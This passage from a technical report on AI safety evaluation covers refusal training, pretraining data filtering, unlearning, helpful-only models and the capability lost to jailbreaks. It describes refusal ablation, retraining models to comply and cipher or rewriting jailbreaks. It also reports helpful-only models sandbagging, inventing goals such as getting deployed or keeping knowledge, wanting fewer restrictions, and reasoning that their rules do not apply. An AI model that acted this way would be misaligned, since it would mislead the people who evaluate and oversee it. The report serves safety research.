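An attacker may be able to overcome a model's tendency to refuse or stop early, but no prompt can restore knowledge the model has lost. Refusals can rise sharply with little loss of ability. Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model lost less than one point on the reasoning tests, but its refusals of harmless requests that looked suspicious rose from about 5% to 48%. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered that rate to 22%. A tester who used borderline biology questions and counted refusals as wrong answers would have mistaken the refusals for a collapse in ability.

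Nikolić and colleagues avoid this error by reporting how often a model answers separately from how often its answers are correct. Their accuracy figures could still mislead if the questions a model answers are easier than those it refuses. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which measures the drawbacks of safety training across languages, instead compares four large open-weight models with copies that researchers edited to remove refusals. This gives each model a counterpart that doesn't refuse, but the comparison is sound only if the editing did not itself damage the copies.

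### Teaching a model to refuse math

Nikolić and colleagues also directly tested whether refusals damage other abilities. They taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to treat math, a harmless subject, as forbidden. They fine-tuned one version on roughly 9,000 to 10,000 examples. For another, they left the weights unchanged and put the prohibition in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The fine-tuned model refused 95% of grade-school math questions, and the model with the system prompt refused 70%.

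They then tested the models on subjects that were still allowed, without any attack. The model that refused math answered 1,425 questions on social science and the humanities, and the model that refused biology solved the easiest level of problems in a competition math set.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Refuses math: accuracy on social science and humanities | Refuses biology: accuracy on math |
|---|---|---|
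| Before | 0.836 | 0.885 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.846 | 0.870 |
| With a system prompt | 0.841 | 0.912 |

Nikolić and colleagues found no significant difference. With the system prompt, the math score rose by almost three points. This gives a sense of the noise, because a prompt changes no weights and so cannot add or remove knowledge. The largest drop from fine-tuning was half that size.

These controls show that a small model can learn to refuse one subject almost completely without getting noticeably worse at others. They provide less evidence about the forbidden subject, since the model won't answer questions on it. Nikolić and colleagues instead argue indirectly that the alignment tax was small at most, because their least damaging attack recovered nearly all the original accuracy. The argument is sound for attacks that only changed the prompt. But one attack retrained the model on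 correct answers, which could have restored lost skill as well as stopping the refusals.

Frontier models differ from this setup because their developers train them to refuse many kinds of dangerous work, some of it closely related to legitimate science, and may repeat the training as new attacks appear. This training could make a model worse at projects that take days without lowering its scores on short questions. The closest evidence from a frontier model, OpenAI's paired biology scores for GPT-6 Astra, agrees with the Llama controls, but neither measures what the trained model can do on tasks it refuses.

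### Removing knowledge instead of teaching refusal

Refusals and classifiers "don't change the knowledge stored in the underlying model," according to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. A developer can change that knowledge by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data.

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data, then trained a model from scratch on the rest (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). The model scored 30.8% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the knowledge the test could detect (2.9 of 8.7 points). Performance on general knowledge,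 prose and code did not drop significantly.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered more aggressively. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of pretraining documents. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion weights, scored at chance on one version of a hazardous biology test but kept their general abilities. The missing knowledge was hard to restore, even with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

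Filtering training data may work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. With tokens removed, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both effects were weaker in smaller models.

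Filtering training data can also remove useful knowledge. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures of safe text, refusals and rewritten harmful documents. The models' average scores on general tests ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2%. But a model trained only on safe text scored 6.0% on trivia questions, compared with 12.7% for one whose training included the rewritten documents from the start.

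How long the loss lasts is less certain. In *DETER* (2026), the largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. A model whose developers had also suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining needed about 2.1 million tokens, equal to only 0.01% of its pretraining data. These results may differ from those of O'Brien and colleagues partly because O'Brien's team tested whether models could answer questions, and a model can become fluent in medical prose before it has relearned the facts.

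Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge after pretraining, usually by further training against the unwanted subject. It takes less compute than repeating pretraining on filtered data, but is much less durable. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous subjects. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text undid much of its effect, which suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights.

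### When the helpful-only version shares the loss

A helpful-only model inherits the effects of all earlier training. If the developer filtered the pretraining data, the production and helpful-only models share a base model and have the same gap in their knowledge, so a low helpful-only score reflects a real limit of both. If the developer applied unlearning only to the production model, the helpful-only model still has the knowledge, and its score overestimates what someone using the public product can get.

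| What the developer did | Production model | Helpful-only version | Helpful-only score, for an attacker who can only send prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered the shared pretraining data | Lacks the knowledge | Lacks it too | No distortion |
| Applied unlearning before making the helpful-only version | Knowledge suppressed | Suppressed, unless later training revived it | Fair, or an overestimate |
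| Applied unlearning after making the helpful-only version | Knowledge suppressed | Knowledge intact | Overestimate |

Helpful-only training could revive knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, as the encyclopedia text did for O'Brien and colleagues. The developer would then measure an ability that attackers might not reach with prompts alone. The score would be more realistic for an attacker who had stolen the weights, because that attacker could revive the knowledge in the same way.

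*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes GRAM, a method in which a model stores what it learns about each sensitive field in a separate set of neurons, or module, that the developer can later delete. In tests on models with up to 5 billion weights, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the data. With four modules, the developer can produce 16 possible models from a single training run by choosing which modules to keep. A helpful-only test would be a fair stand-in only if it used the same modules as the public version. Anthropic, which developed GRAM with the research firm AE Studio, has not applied it to any production model.

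Outsiders often can't tell which of these cases applies to a given model. OpenAI disclosed that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the pretraining data of its 2025 open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that the leading companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

Even when both models share a gap in knowledge, an attacker may be able to exceed the helpful-only score. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered hazardous biology questions well when the relevant passage was in the prompt. A helpful-only test without documents or a search tool could therefore underestimate what an attacker with both could get, although O'Brien and colleagues note that such a person could just read the search results. Larger models may also need less help. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026)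 lists as unresolved whether dangerous abilities can emerge from the harmless data left after filtering, and how the answer changes with scale.

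## Does removing refusals change the model in other ways?

Removing refusals can change a model's other behavior, so a production model and its helpful-only version can perform differently on a test even when they have the same knowledge. Researchers have found helpful-only models that still refuse some requests, underperform on purpose, or agree with users who are plainly wrong. Most of these faults concern the model's character more than its skill, but leftover refusals and deliberate underperformance lower test scores. A developer who treats such a score as an upper limit will therefore underestimate what attackers can extract.

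### How a helpful-only model comes about

A developer can leave refusals out of post-training altogether. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI researchers made this way, by filtering refusals out of the sample conversations and then training the model to answer every query. This method leaves no safety training to undo, but it produces a separate branch of the model, which may lack other things the production model learned from the same conversations, such as how to respond to someone in distress. The GPT-4o version scored 7% on a measure of misaligned behavior because of a few narrow faults, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, rather than general misbehavior.

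A developer can also retrain a finished model to comply. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before publishing its weights (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). It continued reinforcement learning with a reward for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with some tuning the model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA. Because retraining starts from the finished model, the new version keeps most of its abilities. But the model may also learn things from the new examples that the developer didn't intend, such as their tone and their apparent attitude to harm.

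In refusal ablation, someone who has a model's weights edits them, without retraining, to suppress an internal signal associated with refusing. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a signal in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. Because the edit doesn't train the model on anything new, the rest of its behavior should change little, but any other ability that relies on the same signal will get worse.

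The method used to remove refusals affects which attackers the helpful-only model can stand in for. Someone who downloads or steals the weights will probably retrain or ablate the model, and their copy will have the resulting side effects. Someone who can only send prompts uses the production model, which has none of them. A helpful-only model with serious side effects could therefore be a fair stand-in for an attacker who has the weights, but a poor one for a user with a good jailbreak.

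### Faults in existing helpful-only models

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), by researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows training programs, studies these side effects in detail. The researchers tested helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, an ablated copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and Jinx, a public helpful-only model based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Zhao and Dong (2025), in *Jinx*, released a series of helpful-only models because AI companies kept theirs private.

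Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful requests on StrongREJECT, a standard set of such requests, and on several other tests. Opus 4.5 did so to a lesser extent, and the other models complied with almost everything. When the researchers questioned Sonnet 4.5 and Jinx after a harmful answer, both often disowned it and expressed regret. They had evidently learned to comply without acquiring a consistent character that would explain their compliance.

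To test for sandbagging, the researchers assigned each model a goal, then gave it simple arithmetic problems and information that a high score would interfere with the goal. The production version of Opus 4.5 often recognized the setup as a test and rejected it. The helpful-only version underperformed much more often, and in its written reasoning it put the assigned goal ahead of correct answers. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their production versions, or less. An ordinary biology test doesn't give the model a reason to fail, so this result does not show that past helpful-only scores for Opus 4.5 were too low. It is more relevant to long simulated tasks, in which the model has a goal and may come across documents about its own evaluation.

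Most of the models also supported users who expressed delusions. Training a model never to refuse requests may also teach it not to question false statements. The models could follow other system prompts, but they kept helping with harmful requests even when instructed to refuse in the system prompt.

Some helpful-only models showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Jinx was the worst. When asked innocuous open-ended questions, it suggested crimes, said it wanted world domination and sometimes made up instructions to ignore human laws. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers far less often, usually saying it wanted fewer restrictions so that it could help users better.

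Removing refusals from Qwen3.5 did not make it answer candidly on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Alibaba trains the Qwen models not to answer questions on these subjects. The original Qwen3.5 refused or followed the party line on 93.5% of the researchers' questions about them, including party-line answers to 72.5%. The ablated copy stopped refusing and gave party-line answers to 96.5%.

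The table gives the expected effect of each fault on a test of dangerous capability, inferred from the behavior rather than measured.

| Fault | Helpful-only models that showed it | Expected effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover refusals | Sonnet 4.5, sometimes Opus 4.5 | Down, if refusals count as wrong |
| More sandbagging than the production version | Opus 4.5 | Down, if the model sees a reason to do badly |
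| Agreeing with delusions | Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5, Jinx, ablated Qwen | None on fixed-answer questions; down on projects where someone has to catch mistakes |
| Regret after harmful answers | Sonnet 4.5, Jinx | None on single questions; possibly down in long conversations |
| Ignoring instructions to refuse | Most | None |
| Emergent misalignment | Jinx, ablated Qwen, Sonnet 4 | Usually none; up where the score depends on willingness to deceive |
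| Party-line answers | Jinx, ablated Qwen | None outside the censored subjects |

Most of these faults would lower a helpful-only model's score or leave it unchanged. However, a misaligned model might do better in a simulated influence campaign than a jailbroken production model that still tends to avoid deceiving people, and human raters might overrate a model that agrees with them. In the earlier formula, A = H + d − j + e, a lower helpful-only score means a larger d, the production model's advantage in ability. Leftover refusals and sandbagging therefore make the test underestimate what an attacker can extract, unless the attacker loses at least as much in getting past the safeguards.

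### How far better training repairs the faults

To learn where the faults come from, the researchers made their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They started with a simple method: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on compliance with harmful requests, plus math problems to preserve general ability. These models had many of the same faults. They were somewhat misaligned, and became more so as training went on. They were also sycophantic and hard to steer, and they quickly expressed regret for their harmful answers.

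Fine-tuning of any kind can disturb a model, so the researchers ran a control that replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data. The control models still rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no serious misalignment, so the harmful examples were responsible rather than fine-tuning itself. The amount of misalignment also varied with which model had written the compliant answers, even when the requests were identical.

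The researchers' experiments give little support to the idea that base models, which have had only pretraining and so were never trained to refuse, are a cleaner starting point. After training on only harmless math conversations, some of these models followed instructions on other subjects but often refused harmful requests, probably because pretraining text now contains many examples of AI assistants refusing. When the researchers trained base models to comply, emergent misalignment was often more common than when they started from a safety-trained model.

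They had more success with character training, which teaches a model to act consistently as the character described in a document called a constitution. They wrote a constitution for a helpful-only assistant and trained models both on the compliance examples and on answering questions about the constitution. For some models, they added a stage of training on AI-written documents based on the constitution.

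Both methods reduced emergent misalignment and regret, made the models better at following instructions to refuse, and reduced censorship in the Qwen models. Compliance with harmful requests stayed high when nobody told the models to refuse. The researchers also looked for misalignment that appeared only under certain conditions. After answering harmful requests, the models trained on synthetic documents gave slightly more power-seeking answers, but still far fewer than other helpful-only models did.

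Character training did not fix sycophancy. Models trained on the synthetic documents sandbagged significantly more than production models or the other helpful-only models, whether or not they had an assigned goal. Without an assigned goal, they occasionally made one up, such as getting deployed or keeping knowledge that developers might remove. These models also had the most coherent helpful-only character and very rarely expressed regret after a harmful answer. A model that does not sandbag would be more useful for measuring capabilities, even if its character were less coherent.

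In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested character training in the opposite direction by teaching gpt-oss-20b a constitution that forbids serious harm. The model's scores on graduate-level science and instruction following dropped after training on synthetic documents but had nearly recovered by the end of training. Character training therefore need not reduce ability much, although a checkpoint from partway through would have looked weaker than the finished model.

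They then rewarded the model for breaking its rules by answering harmful requests written in a particular style. It learned to do so almost as often as a model without character training. In 92% of its harmful answers, its reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the other model. A developer who retrains a production model to comply could similarly end up with one that keeps its rules but finds reasons they don't apply. If it does so by treating a dangerous request as a milder one, it may complete the milder task instead, and a test of the dangerous task will underestimate the model's ability.

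### What removal costs in knowledge and writing

The helpful-only study mostly concerns behavior. For skill, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared open-weight models before and after removing their refusals. They used three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of correct answers to harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons and cyberattacks. The toolkit looks at which of the four options the model considers most probable, so even a model that would have refused gives an answer.
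- Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing.
- Quality is another AI model's rating of its answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

The table below shows accuracy and compliance on biology for Meta's Llama 3 models. Each cell gives the figure for the original model, then a copy retrained on a small set of harmful conversations, then an ablated copy. Dombrowski and colleagues could not make a good ablated copy of the largest model.

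| Weights | Accuracy | Compliance | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 / 0.57 / 0.56 | 0.02 / 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.80 / 0.58 / 0.81 |
| 3 billion | 0.66 / 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.03 / 0.70 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.74 / 0.87 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 / 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.00 / 0.73 / 0.98 | 0.93 / 0.70 / 0.92 |
| 70 billion | 0.82 / 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.78 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.84 / 0.98 |
| 405 billion | 0.85 / 0.85 / – | 0.03 / 0.80 / – | 0.97 / 0.92 / – |

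Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed at any model size, which is further evidence that refusal training had left the knowledge in place. Retraining lowered the quality of written answers by 23 points in the 8-billion-weight model but only 5 in the largest. Ablation changed quality by no more than two points. Multiple-choice tests alone would not have shown the damage from retraining, because they don't require the model to write anything.

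Fine-tuning sometimes reduced the models' knowledge, however. Dombrowski and colleagues also fine-tuned models on harmless conversations, to see whether a customer could weaken refusals by accident. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* reports that 1,000 such conversations lowered the cybersecurity accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 from 0.61 to 0.53 in the 32-billion-weight model and from 0.63 to 0.54 in the 72-billion-weight model.

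Ideally, a tester would pose realistic dangerous questions and have experts grade the answers. No public benchmark of this kind exists, and publishing one would be risky. Dombrowski and colleagues instead estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying accuracy by compliance. For the Llama model with 8 billion weights, the calculation is:

- original: 0.73 × 0.00 = 0
- retrained: 0.73 × 0.73 ≈ 0.53
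- ablated: 0.74 × 0.98 ≈ 0.73

The two altered copies have almost the same biology knowledge, but the retrained copy scores 0.20 lower than the ablated one because it still refuses about a quarter of the requests. A developer who used the retrained copy as its helpful-only model would underestimate what someone with the ablated copy could extract.

The difference between the original and altered versions, which Dombrowski and colleagues call the safety gap, grows with model size. Retraining raised the product from about 0.01 to 0.33 in the smallest Llama model and from about 0.03 to 0.68 in the largest. In most of the original models, refusals kept the product below 0.05 regardless of size, so tests with refusals in place would not have shown that the larger models were potentially more dangerous.

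The product is a rough estimate. It assumes that a model answers dangerous requests as accurately as harmless multiple-choice questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues warn that it will be too high if the model is worse at the dangerous ones. Guessing also inflates it, because a model that knew nothing but always complied would score about 0.25. It also doesn't measure the quality of the answers, so the retrained copy's 0.53 does not reflect its poorer writing.

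### Losses in reasoning

Removing refusals can make a model worse at using its knowledge without reducing that knowledge. Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal signal in models from five families and tested the largest from each. Scores on general knowledge, science questions and grade-school math changed by at most 1.5 points. All five models scored 1.0 to 3.5 points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. That test covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, so the refusal signal may have been helping the models reject false claims.

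Later results on knowledge are similar. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) gives scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, for six models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Five models' scores changed by less than a point after ablation. The sixth model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 74.7% to 72.6%, while removing a random signal of the same kind instead left it at 74.8%. The small loss may therefore be specific to the refusal signal, though two points on 1,000 questions could also be chance.

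Removing refusals seems to do more damage to harder reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that four ablated reasoning models generally did worse than the originals on competition math, graduate-level science and difficult logic problems. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) reports changes in grade-school math ranging from a loss of 18.8 points to a gain of 1.5, depending on the model and the software, while general knowledge hardly changed. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) found average changes between −4.2 and +0.9 points across 42 edited models and a loss of 21.4 points in one additional variant. The amount of leftover refusal varied widely.

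Jinx shows the same unevenness. Zhao and Dong removed refusals from several sizes of Qwen3 by what they call a relatively simple recipe.

| Qwen3 model (weights) | Refusals of harmful requests | Graduate-level science | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235 billion | 96% → 0% | 76% → 72% | 94% → 94% |
| 32 billion | 89% → 0% | 67% → 63% | 87% → 80% |
| 14 billion | 86% → 0% | 60% → 59% | 82% → 81% |
| 8 billion | 84% → 0% | 58% → 52% | 75% → 63% |

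Zhao and Dong describe the loss of general ability as minor. That is fair for the 14-billion-weight model, but the smallest model in the table lost 12 points in math, equivalent to seven or eight of the 64 problems. The losses are not related closely enough to model size to predict the loss for another model. Someone who tested the 8-billion-weight Jinx to learn what the original model could do would clearly underestimate the original's reasoning.

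### Character or skill?

Developers can reasonably reply that most of this matters little for their tests. Regret, coldness toward users and party-line views on Chinese politics do not change whether a model can troubleshoot a virology experiment. The worst results come from using simple recipes on small open-weight models, and a large developer can take more care. OpenAI kept gpt-oss's benchmark scores while nearly eliminating refusals, and its two versions of GPT-6 Astra scored about the same on biology tests. Khursheed and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, cite the helpful-only study as evidence that character training helps reduce emergent misalignment and incoherent character.

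For short questions with fixed answers, the reply is convincing as long as the developer reports how often the helpful-only model refused. It is weaker for expert red teaming and long projects, where character and skill are harder to separate. For example, a model that goes along with delusions may not point out that a plan won't work, as a good collaborator would. Sycophancy might partly explain the poor strategic judgment that experts saw in the helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1, though nobody has tested this.

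A developer can easily detect some of the damage by running both versions on difficult but harmless projects, counting refusals separately from wrong answers, and reading the helpful-only model's reasoning for signs that it is holding back. But these checks could miss a model that underperforms only on dangerous tasks and shows no sign of it in its reasoning.

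## How much capability does an attacker lose by jailbreaking?

Jailbreaking a model may remove nearly all of its capability or almost none, depending on the jailbreak, the model and the task. Early tests found heavy losses, which suggested that helpful-only scores greatly overestimate what attackers can extract. Newer models lose much less on short questions, and the most effective attack on them barely reduces their capability. Losses seem larger on long projects, but the evidence from a recent model is preliminary.

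### Jailbreaks that succeed without a useful answer

Researchers usually rate a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which it works. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, which can be misleading. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that translates requests into a rarely spoken language. The answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

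They then built their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, from 313 harmful requests with factual answers that a person with internet access could write within an hour. An AI grader scores each response by how much it would help the attacker:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that complies but is neither specific nor convincing therefore scores zero, the same as a refusal. Souly and colleagues checked the grader against human ratings of 1,361 responses. Its scores were an average of 0.01 higher than the human ratings, compared with 0.48 higher for a method that only looks for refusal phrases.

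Most of the 37 jailbreaks tested on three safety-trained models scored poorly. The best one averaged between 0.72 and 0.74, depending on the model, and only a handful averaged above 0.5 on any model. Choosing the best jailbreak separately for each request raised the average to at least 0.95. Few attackers could do that, because they would have to run all 37 and recognize the best answer. Someone who needs the model's help with a subject often can't tell a good answer from a bad one that sounds confident.

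A low score can mean that the model was still reluctant or that the jailbreak made it less capable. Souly and colleagues ran two experiments to isolate the loss of capability. In the first, they gave the jailbroken requests to Dolphin, an open-weight model that is in effect helpful-only because its developers had trained away its refusals. Dolphin would have answered the plain requests, so any drop in its score had to come from the jailbreak. In the second, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless general knowledge questions for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to reduce performance the most.

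Some published success rates still have the same flaw. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests each. Translation attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% when an AI grader applied StrongREJECT's criteria. In a check of 50 final answers from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. Across all eight attacks, the average success rate was 68.3% by the first measure and 26.8% by the second. The size of the gap is uncertain because their grader was a different AI model from the one Souly and colleagues had validated.

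### Measuring the loss on questions with known answers

StrongREJECT's grader measures whether an answer is specific and convincing, but a convincing answer may still be wrong. Checking harmful answers takes expertise, and a fair measure of loss also needs the score the model would have achieved without a jailbreak. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by using harmless questions that the models were made to refuse. They trained Llama models to refuse math or biology questions. They also reworded grade-school math problems to involve crimes and weapons, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused about 93% of these because of its own safety training. As a control, they reworded the problems again to involve unicorns and other harmless oddities, and kept only those that the model could still solve in that form.

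They ran eight kinds of attack, which ranged from retraining the model to having another AI model rewrite the question. They calculated the jailbreak tax as

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

BaseUtil is the accuracy of the original model, before it learned to refuse. JailUtil is its accuracy under the jailbreak, counting only the questions it answered.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the grade-school problems. The most damaging attack on it reduced that accuracy by 91%, so the jailbroken model solved about 93.9 × 0.09 ≈ 8.5% of the problems it attempted. The largest loss in any experiment was 92%. By contrast, overriding the system prompt, retraining the model and showing it many examples of compliance reduced accuracy little or not at all.

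An attack's success rate did not predict how much capability the model lost. The attack that used many examples preserved the model's ability but got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions. Two attacks that rewrote the question got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, while jailbreaks lowered that model's accuracy by up to 26%. The loss was not consistently larger on harder questions. Under one rewriting attack, the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost more than 80% of its accuracy on the hardest level of competition math, but it lost even more on grade-school problems.

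Some of this loss probably came from the rewriting model damaging the question. If it drops a number or changes a condition, no model can recover the right answer to the original problem. In one version of the attack, Nikolić and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the rewriter to change only the surrounding context, but it may still have changed the question. Rewriting attacks were among the most effective in Souly and colleagues' tests, where the requests were open-ended and a loose paraphrase could still bring back useful information. The loss measured on math may therefore overstate the loss for general advice, and be more realistic for requests where an exact quantity or condition matters.

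### The loss shrinks on stronger Claude models

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much capability newer Anthropic models lose when jailbroken. They collected 28 jailbreaks from the company's bug bounty program, government testers and published research. Nineteen disguise text with a cipher, and the others use methods such as role-play or misleading instructions. Most came from experienced testers attacking real safeguards, whereas earlier work relied mainly on academic attacks.

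They tested five Claude models on five multiple-choice benchmarks that mainly cover biological knowledge and reasoning. The questions were harmless, so a model would normally answer them without a jailbreak. For each jailbreak, and for the score without one, they tried ten prompting strategies, such as asking the model to reason before answering or to criticize its first answer, and kept the best result. An attacker would also adjust the prompt to the model, and no single strategy was best in more than about a fifth of cases.

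The table shows accuracy without a jailbreak, then the average accuracy under the 28 jailbreaks, with the relative loss in parentheses.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 → 39.1 (39.5%) | 85.9 → 70.9 (17.5%) | 92.4 → 87.3 (5.5%) |
| WMDP Bio (knowledge related to biological weapons) | 82.2 → 55.1 (33.0%) | 88.7 → 83.5 (5.9%) | 89.9 → 87.8 (2.3%) |
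| VCT Text (virology troubleshooting) | 47.9 → 32.7 (31.7%) | 70.8 → 62.4 (11.9%) | 71.9 → 67.4 (6.3%) |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 → 37.5 (30.2%) | 67.6 → 64.6 (4.4%) | 66.7 → 66.7 (0.0%) |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6 → 39.7 (31.1%) | 75.8 → 62.7 (17.3%) | 97.0 → 73.2 (24.5%) |
| Mean relative loss | 33.1% | 11.4% | 7.7% |

The same formula gives the relative losses. Haiku 4.5 loses (64.6 − 39.1) / 64.6 = 39.5% on GPQA, and Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking loses (92.4 − 87.3) / 92.4 = 5.5%. The models in between follow the trend, with mean losses of about 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Opus 4.5.

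CloningScenarios is the exception. Maximum thinking raised Opus 4.6's score by 21 points without a jailbreak but by only 10.5 points with one, so the relative loss grew from 17.3% to 24.5%. The questions are long, and the median jailbreak added almost 16,000 tokens to them. Without this benchmark, the mean loss for Opus at maximum thinking would be 3.5% instead of 7.7%. The benchmark is small (its baseline scores are all consistent with a set of 33 questions), so a few questions have a large effect on the mean. But long questions that require planning are closer to a real project than short questions about facts.

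Zhu and colleagues found that much of the improvement came from models' ability to read the disguised text. In a sample of GPQA transcripts, successful decoding was strongly correlated with correct answers (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced Haiku's capability substantially but reduced the stronger models' capability by less than 10%. Jailbreaks that added more text generally reduced capability more (a rank correlation of 0.69), but the study detected no effect from how unusual the text was.

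Jailbreaking also reduced performance more on questions that require reasoning than on questions that require recall. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. Zhu and colleagues suggest that understanding a complicated jailbreak may compete with reasoning about the question, though they did not test this explanation. They call the pattern only suggestive because it rests on five benchmarks, which also differ in length and subject.

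Two features of the test could make the losses look smaller than they are. First, GPQA questions have four options, so guessing alone gives 25%. If only the part of the score above 25% counts as ability, Haiku lost 25.5 of 39.6 points, or 64%, and Opus at maximum thinking lost 5.1 of 67.4 points, or 8%, which widens the gap between the models. Second, some of the prompting strategies gave the model the answer options in ordinary text after the disguised question. A model that only partly understood the question could use the options to work out what it was about, but someone asking an open-ended question would have no options to give it.

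### Why the two papers disagree about stronger models

Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was no smaller for more capable models. Across versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, the losses remained similarly high for most attacks. Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models lost less capability under nearly every jailbreak. The two results are compatible if the attacks cause their losses in different ways.

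A stronger model can overcome a jailbreak that makes the question hard to read. Zhu and colleagues applied their jailbreaks by fixed rules that keep the whole question, so a model that decodes it correctly has everything it needs. In the Llama experiments, the attacks that reduced capability most had another AI model rewrite the question. If the rewriting removed or distorted something, a more capable model could not recover it. The least damaging attacks in those experiments reduced capability very little at any model size, so a larger model had almost no loss to reduce.

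The Llama models also differed less in ability than their sizes suggest, so a modest effect of capability would have been hard to see among them. The model with 405 billion weights scored 82.8% on the biology questions and 95.1% on grade-school math, compared with 79.2% and 93.9% for the one with 70 billion. By contrast, the Claude models' scores on GPQA ranged from 64.6% to 92.4%, and the best result came from a model that could reason at length before answering.

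Finally, Zhu and colleagues used each model's best prompting strategy, which helped the stronger models more. Haiku 4.5 most often did best when asked for the answer directly, while Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking most often did best when it first had to decode the question in full. Using one prompt for every model would have understated the stronger models' advantage.

These explanations are plausible but untested, because the two papers share no models and few attacks. The Claude results are the better guide to current frontier models, which can reason at length and face the kinds of attack that Zhu and colleagues collected. The Llama results are still a good reason to expect large capability losses from any jailbreak that changes the question.

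### One good jailbreak is enough

To be useful, a jailbreak has to get past the classifiers and preserve the model's ability. The average loss across 28 jailbreaks gives equal weight to the few that an attacker would choose, those that ruin the answers, and those that the classifiers nearly always block, so it does not describe any particular attacker's loss.

Zhu and colleagues measured both properties on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the three models that Anthropic protects with its classifiers. They applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology requests and recorded how often the latest classifier failed to block the exchange. The last column below multiplies that rate by the share of ability that remains, as a rough measure of what an attacker gets from a single attempt.

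| Jailbreak | Exchanges not blocked | Ability lost | Rough share of ability obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
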